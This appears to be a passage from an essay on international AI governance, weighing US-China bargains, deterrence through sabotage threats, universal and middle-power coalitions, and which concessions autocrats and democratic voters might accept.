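To an autocrat, the coalition can look like a plan to remove him. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei has also advocated using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A ruler who believes this is the aim has a strong reason to race. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which countries arm against each other because each sees the other's defensive measures as aggressive. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that democracies need to be able to defend themselves, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants.

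Amodei has since given China a larger role in his proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Countries need not take these steps strictly in order. However, any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the last step as coordinating with China on safety while keeping the export controls on chips.

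These aims conflict. China would have to accept limits that helped keep it behind, which is roughly what Stalin refused in 1946. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September plan an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance. Beijing would find the controls easier to accept if the coalition said what would end them, such as several years of inspections that found nothing.

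### A bargain between Washington and Beijing

In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which some laws now impose extra scrutiny. Members would keep any group of more than 16 advanced chips in a declared and monitored facility and forbid research that brought superintelligence closer. Other countries could join.

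Most of the leading developers are in these two countries, so the bargain resembles the illustration's case in which the two large developers join. Two governments can also agree on terms faster than 190 can. Neither would have to change its political system. In this case a ruler who wants to stay in power has a reason to join, because AI that nobody controlled would end his rule too.

However, two servers can hold 16 advanced chips, so inspectors would have to look for very small sites. Enforcing the research ban would mean tracking what scientists work on. An autocracy could do that more easily than a democracy, where researchers could go to court, but a rival would find it harder to verify the autocracy's enforcement. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever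 wins AI wins".

Rendall and colleagues see more room for agreement than this suggests. They find little sign, at least in public, that China is racing to superintelligence, and they cite the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of a race almost entirely to American sources. The United States hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. But China might start racing if it came to believe the story.

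They recommend cooperating on safety research first, because that could succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail. Barrett has a further category for goods that depend on the single best effort. For example, one laboratory that invents a vaccine can protect everybody. Similarly, if one country found a reliable method of controlling AI and published it, others would probably adopt it, because no government wants to lose control of its own systems or see a rival lose control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Safety research can be harder to share than information about locks, because a method that makes AI more obedient may also make it more useful to an army.

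A two-power bargain also excludes every other country. Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that other countries could lose influence over rules that the two leaders write. They might also suspect that the rules protect the leaders' position. India has made that complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades, and it stayed out of the treaty and built a bomb. If the bargain is to widen later, the two powers probably need to give latecomers a say in changing the rules from the beginning.

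### Deterrence without an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. If one country seemed close to dominating the others through AI, the others could sabotage its project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. Each country would expect this and hold back. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists to some degree.

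Deterrence is attractive because it hardly depends on regime type. Nobody has to get a treaty through the US Senate or trust a dictator to keep it. Deterrence also protects an autocrat against an entente that builds AI to overthrow him.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project would reliably deter it. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and the two leading countries have nuclear weapons, so bombing a data centre could start a nuclear war. Governments would find it hard to believe that a rival would take that risk over what looked like ordinary software development. They would also have to judge how far a rival's project had advanced, which is much harder than counting missiles. A closed country could see more of an open rival's progress than the rival could see of its own, and either might attack because it had guessed wrong. Deterrence is perhaps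 more useful for enforcing an agreement against members that cheat.

### Every country from the start

A universal body would leave no outsiders for its members to race against. It would also be hard to portray as an alliance against anyone, which matters to China, and it would give smaller countries a say from the beginning.

A rule that every government can accept may be a weak one. To extend the earlier illustration, suppose all five developers join but agree only to modest measures that cut each one's risk from 3 to 2 per cent. The total risk is then 9.6 per cent. With three strict members instead, it is 7.3 per cent if the outsiders carry on as before and 11.1 per cent if they race. So a weak universal rule is better than a strict partial one only if exclusion would make the outsiders considerably more dangerous.

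Negotiations among all countries are slow and may achieve little, as those on the Pandemic Agreement did. A universal body on AI might need to start with something modest, such as common definitions of an incident, and let the few countries capable of breaking strict rules negotiate those among themselves.

Autocracies can also change a universal body from inside without altering its formal mandate. Democracy Without Borders cites the UN committee that decides which private organizations may take part in the UN's work. In 2016, Azerbaijan, China, Russia and other members voted down an application from the Committee to Protect Journalists. The UN committee's parent body reversed the decision two months later, which suggests that a right of appeal to a larger group is a useful protection. Democracy Without Borders still advises democracies to stay in bodies of mixed membership, because countries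 solve most of their common problems there.

### Middle powers together

Some writers would rely on countries that are not leading in AI, such as Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Alex Amadori and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these countries agree not to build superintelligence and use trade restrictions to deter the leading powers from building it.

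These countries have little chance of winning a race, so they give up less by opposing one. Several of them also make things the leaders need. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialized memory that AI chips use. Regime type would matter less in such a group than in an entente, so the group could admit Gulf monarchies, which have money and large data centres.

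Middle powers would achieve very little by restraining only themselves, like the three small developers in the illustration, whose joining cut the total only from 14.3 to 13.0 per cent. Their influence depends almost entirely on whether they could change what Washington and Beijing do, and many of them rely on the United States for their defence. The Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China since 2019 under American pressure, so Washington already controls at least part of the middle powers' leverage. Threatening to cut off the United States as well would take considerable courage. Middle powers might more realistically host inspections or supply inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing could accept.

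### Terms that a ruler might accept

Whichever states join first, the terms determine whether autocracies can join later. An autocrat weighs existential risk against his chance of staying in power, so the most useful concessions protect his position with the least loss of safety. Six are worth considering, though each involves a tradeoff.

An authority's mandate could be limited to one danger. If a treaty covers only the training of very large AI models, a ruler can work out in advance whom it will affect and whether he needs their support. He also knows that it will not grow into a power to audit his health ministry. But the authority could not deal with a danger nobody foresaw. If small models became able to design viruses, for example, the treaty would not cover them. Members could agree to review the list of dangers covered every few years, but citizens would have no way to add a new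 one.

**The agreement could give the authority no powers over domestic politics.** This concession would probably matter more to an autocrat than all the others together, because the agreement would not require free elections, press freedom or the right to form parties. But it would remove most of what would make the authority democratic. It would also reduce safety, because journalists and whistleblowers catch violations that instruments miss. The agreement could make one narrow exception and protect a scientist's right to speak to inspectors in private and leave the country afterwards, though some rulers would refuse even that. Amodei's condition on AI-powered repression would go much further and would probably keep China out.

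A veto reassures a ruler that other governments cannot add to his duties, but it can also let him block an investigation of his own government, as the Soviet Union could under the Biological Weapons Convention. A treaty can grant a veto over new duties without granting one over inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes close to this. A member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. But no government demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, so even a strong procedure may go unused.

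Weighted votes are a milder protection. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about a sixth of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them alone. If votes in an AI agency were allocated by computing power, neither the United States nor China could be outvoted. But the world's citizens would no longer be equally represented, and smaller countries would lose much of their reason to join.

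**Payments.** Money can compensate the people whose support the ruler needs. It helped persuade China and India to join the Montreal Protocol. Selectorate theory implies that this should be cheaper in an autocracy, where the ruler has fewer supporters to satisfy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have used this to explain why donors so often use aid to buy policies from regimes that depend on few supporters. That dependence also makes the payments ugly, because the money may go straight to the people who keep the ruler in office.

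Payments can also reward a country for creating a danger. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors if it froze its plutonium programme. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret uranium programme. Paying in instalments after each successful inspection reduces what the payer loses if the country cheats, but a government might still start a dangerous project to be paid for stopping it.

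Inspectors threaten a ruler's hold on power much less if they may visit data centres and laboratories but not prisons, police files or party offices. Under this limit, however, they could not search for undeclared sites like those where Iraq hid its nuclear programme in the 1980s, though satellites and records of chip sales could make up for some of this. The authority would also have no check on how a government uses its AI at home, so a data centre could pass every safety inspection while helping the police find dissidents.

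A right to leave makes joining less risky for autocrats, and for democracies whose voters may change their minds. It also partly addresses the fear that a global authority could become an inescapable tyranny. But a member could prepare in secret, then leave and race to build a dangerous AI system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and a training run of the kind regulators now watch can take about that long. The notice period therefore has to be longer than the time a country would need to build the dangerous system, and inspections have to continue throughout. Members could also agree that, if they leave, they will return any chips they received for joining.

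An agreement with all six concessions would be a treaty with inspection (the second of the four levels of authority), perhaps with a little majority voting. A party leadership that feared an accident might well accept it. But it would fall far short of a democratic global authority, and the people it protected would have almost no say in it.

### What voters in democracies will support

Concessions that win over an autocrat can reduce support among voters in democracies. According to Democracy Without Borders, citizens of democracies are much more willing to support cooperation with other democracies than with autocracies, and some are openly hostile to autocratic partners. Elected leaders may therefore have less freedom to work with autocracies as those countries become more important to global problems. But support rises sharply when leaders tie cooperation to concrete security or economic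 interests.

This favours an entente over the two-power bargain and the universal body. It also affects which terms are possible. Voters may readily accept inspections of Chinese data centres, because these make their own country safer, but payments to the Chinese government would be much harder to defend in an election.

How leaders talk about a rival probably matters too. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, cites research in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against common threats. Falcucci concludes that Amodei's warnings about China make it harder to win support at home for the cooperation Amodei asks for. He would rather stress what both sides stand to lose. The research concerns the public, and leaders sometimes ignore the public on foreign policy.

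Public suspicion has not always prevented agreements. The US Senate approved the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, five years after President Reagan called the country an evil empire. The treaty was easy to present as a gain because Moscow had to destroy more missiles than Washington. Reagan was also a well-known anti-communist, so it was difficult to accuse him of weakness. The terms of AI agreements will seldom be so favourable to the democratic side.

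### Whether a bargain strengthens repression

Even if voters approved an agreement with an autocrat, they might be wrong to, because it can give him money, respectability and technology to use against his own people. Giving medicines instead of cash only partly solves this, because a government that no longer has to buy medicines can spend the savings on its police.

Sharing technology with autocracies is the most serious worry with AI. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues matched records of local unrest in China with the government's purchases of facial-recognition systems. Local governments bought more of these systems after unrest, and the purchases reduced later protest. The companies that won the contracts then produced more new software, including for commercial customers. If a coalition rewarded an autocracy with advanced chips, some of the chips could end up in similar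 surveillance systems.

A coalition can reduce this risk by choosing which rewards it offers. It could offer computing through data centres in other countries, which can refuse certain uses, or lower tariffs on ordinary goods. It could also offer security, for example by promising that members will not use AI to try to overthrow one another's governments. A ruler might value that promise more than chips, but it would also be the hardest reward for many democrats to accept, because they would have to stop helping people who want to be free of him.

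People in autocracies make up three-quarters of the world's population, and they would also die in a global catastrophe. A bargain that makes their ruler slightly more secure in power may still be good for them if it removes a large enough risk. The case for such a bargain is much weaker when the reduction in risk is small or doubtful, particularly if the agreement helps a regime survive for decades.

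Agreements with autocrats sometimes help the autocrats' opponents as well. In the Helsinki accords of 1975, Western governments accepted the borders of eastern Europe, as Moscow had long wanted them to, and the Soviet Union signed human rights commitments in return. Critics called the accords a surrender. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague then formed groups to report violations, citing the text their own governments had signed. The Soviet authorities imprisoned or exiled most of the Moscow group, and it had to disband in 1982.
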